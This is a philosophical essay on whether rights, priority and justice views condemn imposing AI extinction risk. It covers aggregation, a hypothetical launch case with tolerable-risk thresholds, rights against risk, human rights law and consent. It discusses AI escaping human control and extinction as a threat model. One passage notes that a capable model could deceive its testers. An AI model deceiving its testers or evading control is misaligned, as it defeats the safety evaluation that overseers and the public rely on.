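# Do rights, priority and justice views also condemn imposing extinction risk through AI?

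## The objection to expected value and the reply that other views agree

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers deserve attention first. Some harms have already happened, and Brauner and Chan (2023) describe two in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. A health system used software to allocate care by need, but the software measured need by past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom institutions had historically spent less. The Dutch tax authority used AI to build risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. The other danger is that developers might build AI systems that nobody can control, and those systems might kill everyone. In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives and scholars from other fields, signed a one-sentence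 statement calling for extinction risk from AI to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* that "AI ethics", which covers bias, privacy and discrimination, and "AI safety", which covers loss of control, overlap as fields, and that many researchers fit neither. They therefore call the two camps that commentators tend to describe a caricature, but they still find real differences. Safety researchers think uncontrollable AI is far more likely than ethics researchers do. The values behind the work also differ. Safety work leans utilitarian and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work focuses on the people who carry the heaviest burdens now. This difference in values leads to a philosophical dispute that would remain even if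 everyone agreed on the probabilities.

### What expected value does with small probabilities

Expected value ordering ranks options by multiplying the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and adding up the results. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. The first replaces faulty triage software in hospitals and is certain to save 1,000 people. The second is AI safety research that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the research saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and expected value ordering ranks it first by eight to one. Yet the research has only a one in a million chance of saving everyone, and otherwise it makes no difference.

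The gap widens once we count future people. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come, based on assumptions they regard as very conservative. On that figure, cutting extinction risk by just one in 100 billion is worth as much as the hospital programme. Much of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, is based on this kind of calculation.

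One way to resist the result is to dispute the probabilities. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the preconditions of an AI catastrophe, such as AI systems that improve themselves, had not appeared after sixty years of research, while job losses and the concentration of power were already evident. This is an empirical claim made in December 2025, and it would no longer hold if those preconditions appeared. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the more careful point that doubts about the leading arguments for AI extinction may raise the relative priority of immediate AI harms, poverty and global health. But an argument from low probability does not challenge the expected value method. It lowers the expected value of preventing extinction, and at some point the hospital has the higher expected value.

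### The objection

The moral objection is that expected value ordering relies on aggregation, adding up gains and losses across different people to decide what to do. In the hospital example, a one-in-a-million improvement in the prospects of each of eight billion people outweighs 1,000 certain deaths.

Curran illustrates the problem with a train. A bystander can stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but stopping it will make every passenger late. It seems clear that she must stop it, however many passengers there are. But if delays add up, the combined inconvenience of enough passengers outweighs the loss of one life. Sceptics about aggregation reply that no person suffers the combined inconvenience. They compare individual complaints instead. A complaint is one person's objection to an option, and it is as strong as what that person stands to lose. Each passenger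 can complain only about being late, which is a weaker complaint than the man's complaint against dying.

A non-aggregative view builds on this thought by denying that many people's smaller claims can add up to outweigh one person's stronger claim. In its strict form, the decision-maker compares complaints in pairs and picks the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Milder versions let claims add up when they are serious enough to be relevant to the competing one, so saving ten people from quadriplegia may come before saving one person from death, but sparing any number of passengers a delay never would. In Curran's own AI example, which has the same structure as the hospital case, a philanthropist chooses between helping ten dying patients and funding AI security research.

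Critics of expected value in AI policy draw on three kinds of moral view, which find fault with the hospital example on different grounds. A rights view holds that nobody may do certain things to a person, even to produce a greater total good. If a tax authority is wronging a family, the family's claim that it stop is no weaker because the money would buy a larger expected benefit elsewhere. The priority view, or prioritarianism, holds that benefits count for more the worse off the recipient is, so helping families in poverty takes priority over helping the average member of humanity. Corrective justice requires wrongdoers, or those who hold the gains, to repair past wrongs. The health system's software continued an old wrong, so particular institutions owe particular patients a remedy, and an equal benefit to somebody else would not provide it.

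In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues combine several of these objections. They object that talk of annihilation makes bias, misinformation and privacy hazards look trivial. They report the charge that the core values of utilitarianism, which are impartiality, well-being and maximisation, are at odds with movements for social justice, and they add that "ethics is about more than doing the math". They want people living now to be able to lead minimally good lives, the global imbalance of wealth and power to be addressed, and researchers to work with the communities who directly experience the harms of AI. These demands differ in kind. A prioritarian, who does not object to using mathematics in ethics, could make the first.

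Of the three families, only rights views usually limit aggregation, and on some of them a right gives way when enough is at stake. A prioritarian weights each benefit by how badly off its recipient is and then sums the weighted benefits, just as a utilitarian sums the unweighted ones. Suppose the 1,000 hospital patients are so badly off that saving one of them counts three times as much as saving an average person. Their total rises to 3,000, still well short of the 8,000 for the research, which also rises because many of the eight billion are badly off too. The label "non-aggregative" hardly fits corrective justice, which concerns who must answer to whom. A commission that assesses reparations for a whole group routinely adds up losses. On the purest non-aggregative views, one must be able to justify a policy to each person, taking each complaint separately.

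### The reply

Some advocates of AI safety reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on expected value, because rights, priority and justice views each support it on separate grounds. This convergence claim has one premise for each family of views.

Extinction would kill the worst off too, but this supports the case for AI safety less than its advocates might hope. A catastrophe that harms the worst off need not harm them most, and Bristow and colleagues report that critics suspect elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to affect them. Giving priority to the worse off can even favor building AI faster, if the sick and the poor would gain most from it.

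*Extinction would violate everyone's rights.* Human rights law gives this premise some support. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, uses three criteria to define an arbitrary deprivation of life: the law does not prescribe it, it is disproportionate to its aim, and less harmful means make it unnecessary. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the proportionality test to AI and concludes that no aim, whether medical research or national defence, could justify development that ended with humanity losing control and dying out. But that conclusion concerns a catastrophe that has already happened. It does not establish how probable extinction must be for development to violate rights, and people deciding about AI today have only probabilities to go on. It is harder to determine whether exposing someone to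 a risk of death violates their rights if they survive.

*Extinction would end every project of repair.* It would leave no institutions to pay reparations and no one to receive them. The philosopher Toby Ord comes near this premise in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ethics of existential risk* lists the five foundations of Ord's case for reducing such risk: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's possible significance in the cosmos. The argument from the past includes the thought that humanity may have duties to acknowledge and remedy its past horrors, and that extinction would remove the chance. This is sound as far as it goes, but spending resources to preserve the chance of repair does not itself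 fulfil the duty to repair.

All three premises have the same form: extinction would destroy something worth caring about, so anyone who cares about it has a reason to prevent extinction. The argument works equally well for art or friendship, and because it is so general, it shows only that nearly everyone has *some* reason to prevent extinction. To show that this reason is the weightiest, one must add that extinction is fairly likely and fairly near, and that people can do something about it.

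The argument also assumes that caring about a value means promoting it. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, which means bringing about more of it, from honouring it, which means acting in keeping with it oneself. Someone who honours the right not to be killed will refuse to kill, but this does not commit her to minimising killings everywhere. To persuade her to change how she spends her time and money, the safety advocate needs her to accept that second commitment.

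So the convergence claim should be split into two claims. The wrongness claim is that all these views condemn imposing a serious extinction risk through AI. The ranking claim is that they all put reducing that risk ahead of remedying AI's present harms. Imposing a risk means exposing others to possible harm by one's own act, rather than failing to protect them from a danger one did not create. For example, a company that launches a dangerous system imposes a risk, but a charity that declines to fund safety research does not.

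The wrongness claim and the ranking claim can each be true without the other. A rule against poisoning wells binds everyone in a village, but it does not settle whether the village should spend its money on guarding the well or on medicine for people who are already ill. The village might also reasonably build flood defences before anything else, even though nobody is to blame for the river. A company can comply with the wrongness claim by not launching, which takes nothing away from any hospital programme. The ranking claim concerns what governments, donors and researchers should do, and most of them have put nobody at risk.

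### Who argues for convergence, and Torres's answer

People have argued for parts of the convergence claim, but a defence of the whole, with all three premises and both conclusions, is hard to find. Ord's list comes closest to a general statement, because several of his foundations do not depend on counting future people. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects utilitarianism outright but defends something close to the wrongness claim, that a small group of people should not get to gamble with the future of civilisation. It argues that utilitarianism is part of the danger, because someone who sums well-being over all sentient beings might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of an enormous population of blissful AIs.

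In May 2023, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, briefly answered the argument from the worst off in response to the one-sentence statement on extinction. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) reproduces the answer in edited form. "If AGI kills everyone, then marginalized groups lose along with everyone else," Torres wrote, referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across the board. But Torres added that if resources pour into preventing hypothetical AGI disasters, marginalised groups also lose, because society will continue to ignore them.

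This answer accepts that extinction would kill the worst off but rejects the ranking. That is consistent, since someone can think it monstrous to gamble with everyone's life and still think that the next million dollars should go to people whom AI is harming today. But rejecting the ranking rests on two further assumptions. One is that extinction is unlikely, which the word "hypothetical" implies and a safety advocate will dispute. The other is that money and attention spent on extinction risk would otherwise go to addressing present harms.

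Critics can cite AlgorithmWatch's report that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. But that figure does not show where the money would have gone otherwise. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that one field's gain is the other's loss if the pool of attention for AI's social effects is fixed, but that publicity for one field may also enlarge the pool. He cites two early studies. Grunewald (2023) tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after extinction risk filled the news in spring 2023, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year, though there were too many confounders for a firm causal conclusion. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who had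 first encountered safety concerns showed greater support for tackling the problems of AI ethics. Neither study is conclusive, but both give reason not to assume that AI safety crowds out AI ethics.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told TIME that he had worked on AI's human rights issues for much longer than he had talked about existential risk, and that he did not see the two as opposed. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replies to people who have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for fear of harming the discussion of child labour. This is a fair answer to those people, but a democracy that discusses both problems must still divide its budget between them.

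Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the statement, reply instead that present harms and extinction risk share two causes: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards companies for releasing them early. They say independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both. If they are right, we have to choose between the two concerns less often than the dispute suggests. They concede that the two sometimes require different work, and in those cases their reply doesn't settle the ranking claim.

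### The launch case

Arguments about AI and extinction usually mix up disagreements about probability, future generations and morality. A hypothetical example, the launch case, keeps them apart. In a community of 100 people, 99 are aged 20 and one is 79, and all will die at 80 unless a developer launches an AI system. If the launch succeeds, it adds 20 years to each life, but with probability *p* it fails and kills everyone at once. The case leaves out future people.

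The choice has real counterparts, though without numbers. Bengio judges that medical breakthroughs that would double life expectancy are not worth much if they come with a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. Decker reaches the opposite conclusion in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that if we care about the preferences of people who are alive now, extinction becomes one risk among many, and we must develop AGI.

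Expected value ordering gives a definite answer once we decide what to sum. Here the unit is years of life still to come.

| | Each 20-year-old | The 79-year-old | All 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 60 | 1 | 99 × 60 + 1 = 5,941 |
| Launch succeeds | 80 | 21 | 99 × 80 + 21 = 7,941 |
| Launch fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A launch yields 7,941 years with probability 1 − *p* and none otherwise. It does at least as well as not launching when

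(1 − *p*) × 7,941 ≥ 5,941, that is, when *p* ≤ 2,000 / 7,941 ≈ 0.252.

A view's tolerable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still permits going ahead. For summed expected years, this is about a 25.2% chance of killing everybody. Launching gains about 1,206 expected years at a 10% risk and loses about 382 at a 30% risk. The old woman barely affects the sum because she contributes only one of the 5,941 years.

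Published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of the threshold. Torres (2025) reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Ord's covers a whole century and includes disasters short of extinction. But they do show that ranking options by expected value does not guarantee caution when only living people count.

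Counting future people makes the tolerable risk far lower. Suppose a failed launch also prevented 100,000 later lives of 80 years each, and that those people would have lived if there had been no launch or if the launch had succeeded. That puts eight million more years at stake, and the tolerable risk drops to 2,000 / 8,007,941, or about one in 4,000. Longtermists are known for being severe because they count those extra years. Leaving the years out makes the comparison with other views fair, since many defenders of those views doubt that people who may never exist have claims on anyone.

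Views that attend to individuals must also choose between two ways of judging the launch. Judging it ex ante means looking at each person's prospects beforehand. Each of the 100 people then faces a gamble between gaining 20 more years and losing whatever time remains, and the question is whether that gamble is good for that person. Judging it ex post means looking at how people fare in each possible outcome. In one of those outcomes all 100 die, 99 of them losing 60 years they would otherwise have had, and the fact that their prospects looked good beforehand does not justify the launch to them.

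## Rights against being exposed to a risk of death

Suppose the developer in the launch case goes ahead at a 10% risk and the system works, so nobody dies and all 100 people gain 20 years. Whether the developer still violated their rights matters a lot for the wrongness claim. If people have a right against deadly harm but not against deadly risk, a rights view can condemn a launch only after it ends in catastrophe.

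Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, wondered whether a detonation might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but three of them who studied the question still called further work on it "highly desirable" in a report dated 1946. Despite this concern, the project had already tested the bomb in July 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, and we now know it could not have. If the people in charge nevertheless wronged the rest of humanity by taking that chance, then imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm results.

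### Risks that come to nothing

Philosophers usually work with smaller cases than extinction. A man enters his neighbour's bedroom while she sleeps, holds a revolver loaded with one bullet to her head, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He leaves, and she never finds out. Discussing such "pure" risks in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, Smith observes that a bystander could have used even extreme force to stop the man, and that the state could legitimately punish him. That suggests he infringed a right of hers, but it is hard to say which one, since she came to no harm.

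In her essay "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove, a seemingly harmless act, and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. As Zimmerman reports in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Thomson claims both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. Zimmerman argues that these claims cannot both be true, and he accepts only the second. Applied to AI, Thomson's claims would mean that a developer whose apparently safe system killed everyone ought not to have killed them, although launching the system was permissible. That may be a fair verdict on the disaster, but it does not help a developer decide beforehand whether to launch.

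The most direct answer is the Risk Thesis, which McCarthy (1997) defends in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. It holds that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. The thesis assumes that an act's expected consequences determine whether it is permissible, so if two acts impose equal risks and are otherwise alike, either both are permissible or neither is, even if only one of them injures someone. McCarthy also gives up the separate right not to suffer harm. Anyone who knowingly harms you imposes a risk on you with a probability of one, so the right against risk already covers the case, and if you held both rights, the wrongdoer would owe you compensation twice for one injury.

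The theory also explains why a bystander may use force against the man with the revolver. Some things people ought not to do, such as being rude, don't justify force. McCarthy suggests that we may use proportionate force against impermissible infringements of rights, and on his view the man infringes a right when he pulls the trigger. By the same reasoning, the developer infringes 100 people's rights at launch, even if everything goes well. It remains open whether that infringement is permissible.

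McCarthy holds that a person exposed to a risk loses something even if she is never injured, because her prospects were worse. On this view, a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm sets her back as much as a certain harm of one unit. Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) starts from the fact that people create most of the risks of modern life and impose them on one another, so those risks are open to moral assessment. In an earlier article, Oberdiek had argued that imposing a risk is wrong unless something justifies it. According to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, this argument has to hold for risks that never lead to injury, and it cannot rely on the victim's distress.

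He thinks the loss is to the person's autonomy, which can suffer even when her body is unharmed. The usual illustration is a field in which somebody has hidden traps. A walker who happens to miss them all has still lost something, because some paths she could have chosen were no longer safe. The account fits AI well in one respect, since nobody can move out of range of a system that might kill everyone. It fits less well in another, because the traps make some paths worse than others, whereas a risk of extinction adds the same danger to every path and doesn't change the walker's reasons for choosing between them. A defender of the autonomy account has to add that losing safety in all one's options is worse than losing it in some. That seems right, but the objection then rests mostly on the danger of dying rather than on the loss of autonomy.

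### The paralysis problem

A right against every risk of death would forbid far too much, including driving near pedestrians and using a gas stove in an apartment building. The classic discussion is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state on the basis of strong individual rights. Nozick asks how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate someone's rights. He considers a cutoff based on expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, which rules out a minimum size of harm, and Nozick finds it difficult to imagine a principled way to draw the line.

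If, for illustration, a death counts as a loss of $10 million, or a billion pennies, then a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is as bad in expectation as stealing a penny from him, and should also violate his rights. McCarthy, for the sake of an example, puts the risk of death from driving past someone at one in ten million, which is 100 times higher. On such a view AI developers do violate everyone's rights, but bus drivers also violate the rights of everyone they drive past, so the claim that the developers act wrongly is true only in a trivial sense.

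One solution is a probability threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above it. Thomson suggested this and then rejected it. Any threshold would be arbitrary, but so are speed limits, which are still workable. McCarthy has a better objection. In his example, a man could pay to dispose of a noxious chemical safely, but is tempted to dump it in a pond or a river. Using the pond would expose one neighbour to a one in 100,000 risk of death, while using the river would expose a million people to a risk of one in a million each. If the threshold lies between those two probabilities, only using the pond infringes a right, even though using the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the expected deaths from using the pond.

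The same problem arises when many acts each stay below a risk limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Nozick recognized that many acts can each be too safe to worry about and still be dangerous together. He thought banning them all would be needlessly strict, but that a state of nature has no central body to decide which may go ahead. Similarly, unless some authority divides a total risk limit among AI companies, each can stay within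 its own limit while their combined risk exceeds any reasonable total.

Another way to avoid paralysis is to restrict the right to *unjustified* risks, which rules out Russian roulette but allows driving. McCarthy objects to the general strategy on the grounds that a right against impermissible acts cannot explain why an act is impermissible. Someone who says that a launch violates the right against unjustified risk must first show that the risk is unjustified, which already settles whether the launch is permissible. The right may still be useful for identifying the people whom the developer has wronged and who may demand an answer, but it does not determine how much risk the developer may impose.

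McCarthy keeps the right against all risks but denies that rights are absolute. If you are away on holiday and I need a little of your medicine to save my life, I may take it, but because it is yours I owe you compensation. He adopts Thomson's principle that infringing a right is permissible when the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. The good required therefore increases with the risk. An ordinary drive needs little good to justify it, speeding needs something like a critically injured passenger, and no normal benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* treats this strategy, in which every infringement creates a duty to compensate, as the main rival to a threshold.

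Driving in the country for pleasure and playing Russian roulette with a million-chamber gun might impose the same one-in-a-million risk for the same amount of fun, yet many people would forbid only the roulette. McCarthy suspects that they are reacting to the player's intentions. AI companies do not intend anyone's death, so they resemble the driver in this respect, which helps their case slightly.

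How much good is sufficient? McCarthy says it must probably be much greater than the burden, and gives no figure. The launch case shows how much hangs on the figure. Let *k* be the number of times by which the expected good must exceed the expected burden. For each 20-year-old, success adds 20 years and failure takes away 60, so the launch is permissible when

(1 − *p*) × 20 ≥ *k* × *p* × 60, that is, when *p* ≤ 1 / (1 + 3*k*).

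If the good need only equal the burden, the tolerable risk is 25%, almost the same as for summed expected years. If the good must be ten times as great, the tolerable risk is about 3.2%, and at 100 times it is about 0.33%. McCarthy also allows that some burdens may be so heavy that no good could justify them. His theory therefore creates a strong presumption that launching is wrong, but it does not condemn every launch. It is stricter than ranking options by expected value whenever *k*, the required ratio of good to burden, is above one.

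His view of compensation raises a separate problem for extinction. He argues that in most cases people who impose risks should follow the "Natural Lottery Rule", which requires them to compensate those who actually come to harm and pay the others nothing. A guarantee of full compensation leaves each person's prospects no worse than before. The rule is also easy to administer, and applying it doesn't require knowing the probability of harm. Nozick worries that it fails for death, since the dead cannot be compensated, and suggests that a living person might sell the right to any payment due after his death. Both the rule and Nozick's suggestion require survivors, and human extinction would leave no claimants, courts or insurance companies.

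So the developer would have to pay everyone in advance. If we again value a death at $10 million, a 10% risk would require paying each person $1 million. For eight billion people, that is $8 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year. A one-in-a-million risk would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion in all. A company might conceivably raise $80 billion, but it could never raise $8 quadrillion, which counts heavily against launching at a 10% risk if permission depends on compensation.

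Nozick's discussion of prohibition is surprisingly unfavorable to such a company. He holds that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they restrict. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive is owed compensation because he loses something that almost everyone else has. But residents near a factory owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using an efficient but very risky process, because he can still earn his living in other ways. An AI developer looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. Nozick admits that the distinction depends on how one describes an activity, since using the dangerous process can also be described as a riskier way of earning a living.

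The last response denies that there is any right against risk and keeps only the right against the harm itself. On this view, a driver who hits nobody infringes nobody's rights, but neither does the man with the revolver, which leaves unexplained why the bystander may use force against him. The view also treats extinction oddly. If the million risks from the chemical in the river are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person dies, so the polluter probably violates somebody's right. A developer who imposes a one-in-a-million risk of extinction will almost certainly violate nobody's, although the expected number of deaths is 8,000 times higher. One could add a duty to avoid acts that might violate rights, but that brings back Nozick's original question of how probable the violation must be.

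### The size of the risk, and whose estimate counts

Published estimates of extinction risk from AI are opinions, some of them collected in surveys. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing. Over a third of them believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but they were not giving a probability. The article adds that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but for this it also cites a second survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran the same year. In that survey, the median answer for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%. Nearly half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero.

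Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In August 2025, Häggström judged the current risk to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". This is one informed person's view, and he grants that others may contest it. Ord's one in ten and Yudkowsky's 95% are also personal judgements. Druzin and his co-authors note that most experts who warn of extinction call the risk unclear rather than highly probable.

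A 10% risk falls within this range, and it is simple to compare with the limits that have come up so far.

| Limit | Highest risk allowed | What a 10% risk does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm worth one penny | 1 in a billion | exceeds it 100 million times over |
| Level that McCarthy treats as high in the pond example | 1 in 100,000 | exceeds it 10,000 times over |
| Launch case, good 100 times the burden | 0.33% | exceeds it about 30 times over |
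| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | exceeds it 5 times over |
| Launch case, good 10 times the burden | 3.2% | exceeds it about 3 times over |
| Launch case, summed expected years | 25.2% | stays below it |

These comparisons favor the critics of AI companies in one way, because the estimates cover AI development as a whole, whereas a right holds against a particular agent doing a particular thing. If a 10% total risk were spread evenly over 50 releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.21%. That is within Aaronson's limit and all three launch-case limits, though it is still about 200 times the risk treated as high in McCarthy's example.

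When informed people disagree this much, a rights view does better to use the probability that the available evidence supports, including evidence the developer could have gathered and didn't. Using the true probability would excuse people who were merely lucky. The chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere was in fact zero, but that does not clear the people who went ahead without knowing it, any more than a jammed revolver would clear the man in the bedroom. Using the developer's own estimate would give the most complacent companies the lightest duties.

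Häggström concludes that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He thinks they have failed to do so, because no finite set of tests covers all the situations a model will encounter in use, and because a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers. International law offers another reason to place the burden of proof on developers. In a dissent in a dispute over French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry pointed out that the party creating a threat may hold much of the information about it.

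Without a limit, this burden of proof brings the paralysis back. Häggström himself notes that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and no pedestrian could prove otherwise to a sceptic. The burden therefore needs a trigger. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has said that a state must take care, even when the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Crossing a street gives no such indication, but serious disagreement among specialists about whether a technology could kill everyone surely does. A developer cannot cite that disagreement as a reason to use the lowest available estimate of the risk.

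### What "everyone's rights" adds

If we consider rights person by person, the number of victims doesn't make extinction a graver violation than a single murder, even though violating everyone's rights sounds worse. Extinction would violate the rights of eight billion people, but no one suffers a worse violation because others suffer one too. The victim of a single murder is wronged as badly as any one victim of extinction.

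If we add up the violations, eight billion are eight billion times as bad as one. This is the same arithmetic as in the hospital example, with "violations" in place of "lives", so a critic who rejected it there has no reason to accept it now.

A defender can accept the first reading for the wrongness claim. If it is wrong to play Russian roulette on one neighbour, it is wrong to play it on a street full of them, however many there are. This works as long as benefits are treated the same way as burdens. Suppose the developer in the launch case adds up everyone's gains, 2,000 years in all, and weighs them against the burden on a single 20-year-old. Even if the good must be ten times the burden, the launch is permissible when (1 − *p*) × 2,000 ≥ 10 × *p* × 60, which allows a 77% chance of killing everyone. Adding up the burdens too lowers the figure to 3.3%, and comparing one person's gains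 with the same person's burden gives 3.2%, as before. Either of these last two methods is defensible, but a rights view that sums benefits and not violations permits more risk than the expected value ordering it was meant to restrain.

McCarthy replies on behalf of the second reading that if dumping the chemical in the pond is impermissible, dumping it in the river for the same benefit must be too. He thinks the most natural explanation is that the rights of the million people aggregate into a stronger moral constraint. He calls the topic of aggregation "notoriously unclear" and does not regard the example as decisive. Still, the example adds only deadly risks to other deadly risks, and the milder non-aggregative views seem to permit this, since they let claims add up when each is serious enough.

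Whether each claim is serious enough depends on the probability of death. By McCarthy's measure, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens the expected life of a person with 60 years to live by about 32 minutes. That loss is comparable to a train delay, and Curran's case was meant to show that delays do not add up to outweigh a life. At a 10% risk, the same person's expected loss is six years, which is clearly serious. The total reading is therefore plausible for the large risks that frighten people like Häggström, but least plausible for the tiny reductions in risk on which the longtermist calculation relies. Someone might answer that a small risk of death differs in kind from a short delay, but that would mean rejecting McCarthy's measure.

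Another reply is that extinction destroys more than the people it kills, such as whatever depends on there being a next generation. That may well be true, but it is not an argument from the rights of everyone alive. However those rights combine, they constrain the people who would violate them. This does not yet settle whether a donor should prioritize preventing a possible violation of everyone's rights over preventing the certain violation of a few people's.

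### The human right to life

A risk that never materialises can violate the right to life, at least in law. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, its 2019 guidance on that right, requires states to exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and says that a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden build on this to argue that the right to life, together with the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate AI because of its potential to cause extinction. Under that principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures.

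The prohibition on arbitrary killing binds states and their agents, but private companies build most advanced AI. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect human rights but impose no legal obligation. A human rights argument therefore has to rely on states' positive duty to protect life against threats from others. The European Court of Human Rights has applied that duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a person, and an AI system that had escaped human control could qualify. The Inter-American Court has held that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities on its territory. A government that hosts AI companies might therefore have duties to people everywhere.

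The duty would be specific. The European Court expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to make those involved take practical steps to protect people at risk. It applied this standard after an explosion at a waste-collection site and after a flood below a reservoir near people's homes. In both cases, it faulted the state for not having acted earlier.

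The argument is weakest on how much evidence triggers the duty. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a threatened person, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. It also rejected a complaint by opponents of a power station's licence because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. It would be hard to show that the risk of extinction from AI meets either standard. Druzin and his co-authors reply that such tests suit threats to identified individuals, and that the Human Rights Committee looks further ahead when the danger is to society at large. They cite a case against Australia in which the Committee considered the effects of rising seas 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because that timeframe allowed Australia to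 act.

The precautionary principle does not close the gap on its own. General Comment 36 endorses precaution for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, so extending it to AI is an argument by analogy. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or merely protects them from legal challenge when they do. The weaker version would still help a government whose AI rules were challenged in a trade dispute. The stronger version might require developers to prove their products safe, but the International Court of Justice has declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. The principle also often requires that measures be cost-effective. Critics of AI regulation such as the legal scholar John McGinnis argue that the loss of benefits from regulation is certain, while there is no consensus that any existential risk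 exists.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives states a reason to regulate AI and doesn't establish how that ranks against their other priorities. General Comment 36 lists threats to life that call for state action, including traffic accidents, industrial accidents, malaria, tuberculosis, widespread hunger and extreme poverty, all of which are killing people now.

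## Consent, expected benefit and competition as justifications

If exposing people to a risk of death needs a justification, AI developers could argue that people have agreed to the risk, that people can expect to gain from it, or that somebody else would impose it anyway. To illustrate the problem of consent, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in his car whether he should try to jump the gap in a bridge that has begun to lift. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the family refuses. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks such a release might endanger.

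The taxi example does not isolate consent, though, because the jump is also a terrible bet. For a passenger with 60 years to live, a 1% chance of death shortens expected life by about seven months, and the jump saves only five minutes. In the launch case, a 20-year-old loses the same seven months to the same risk but has an expected gain of almost 20 years. So if launching at a 1% risk is wrong, it cannot be because launching is a bad bet.

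Häggström doesn't specify the highest extinction risk he would accept. He would not object to a probability of one in 10³⁰. He would take the expected death toll from a one-in-a-million risk very seriously, but he won't call that risk forbidden on that ground alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He condemns the AI companies because he thinks the present risk is far above anything he could accept, and he separately objects that they didn't ask for consent.

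### Asking everyone

Medicine has the most developed rules on consent. They give a single patient with no expertise a veto over some interventions, even if many experts disagree with her (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). If everyone had the same veto over AI and 99.9% of the world agreed to a launch, any one of the other eight million people could still stop it.

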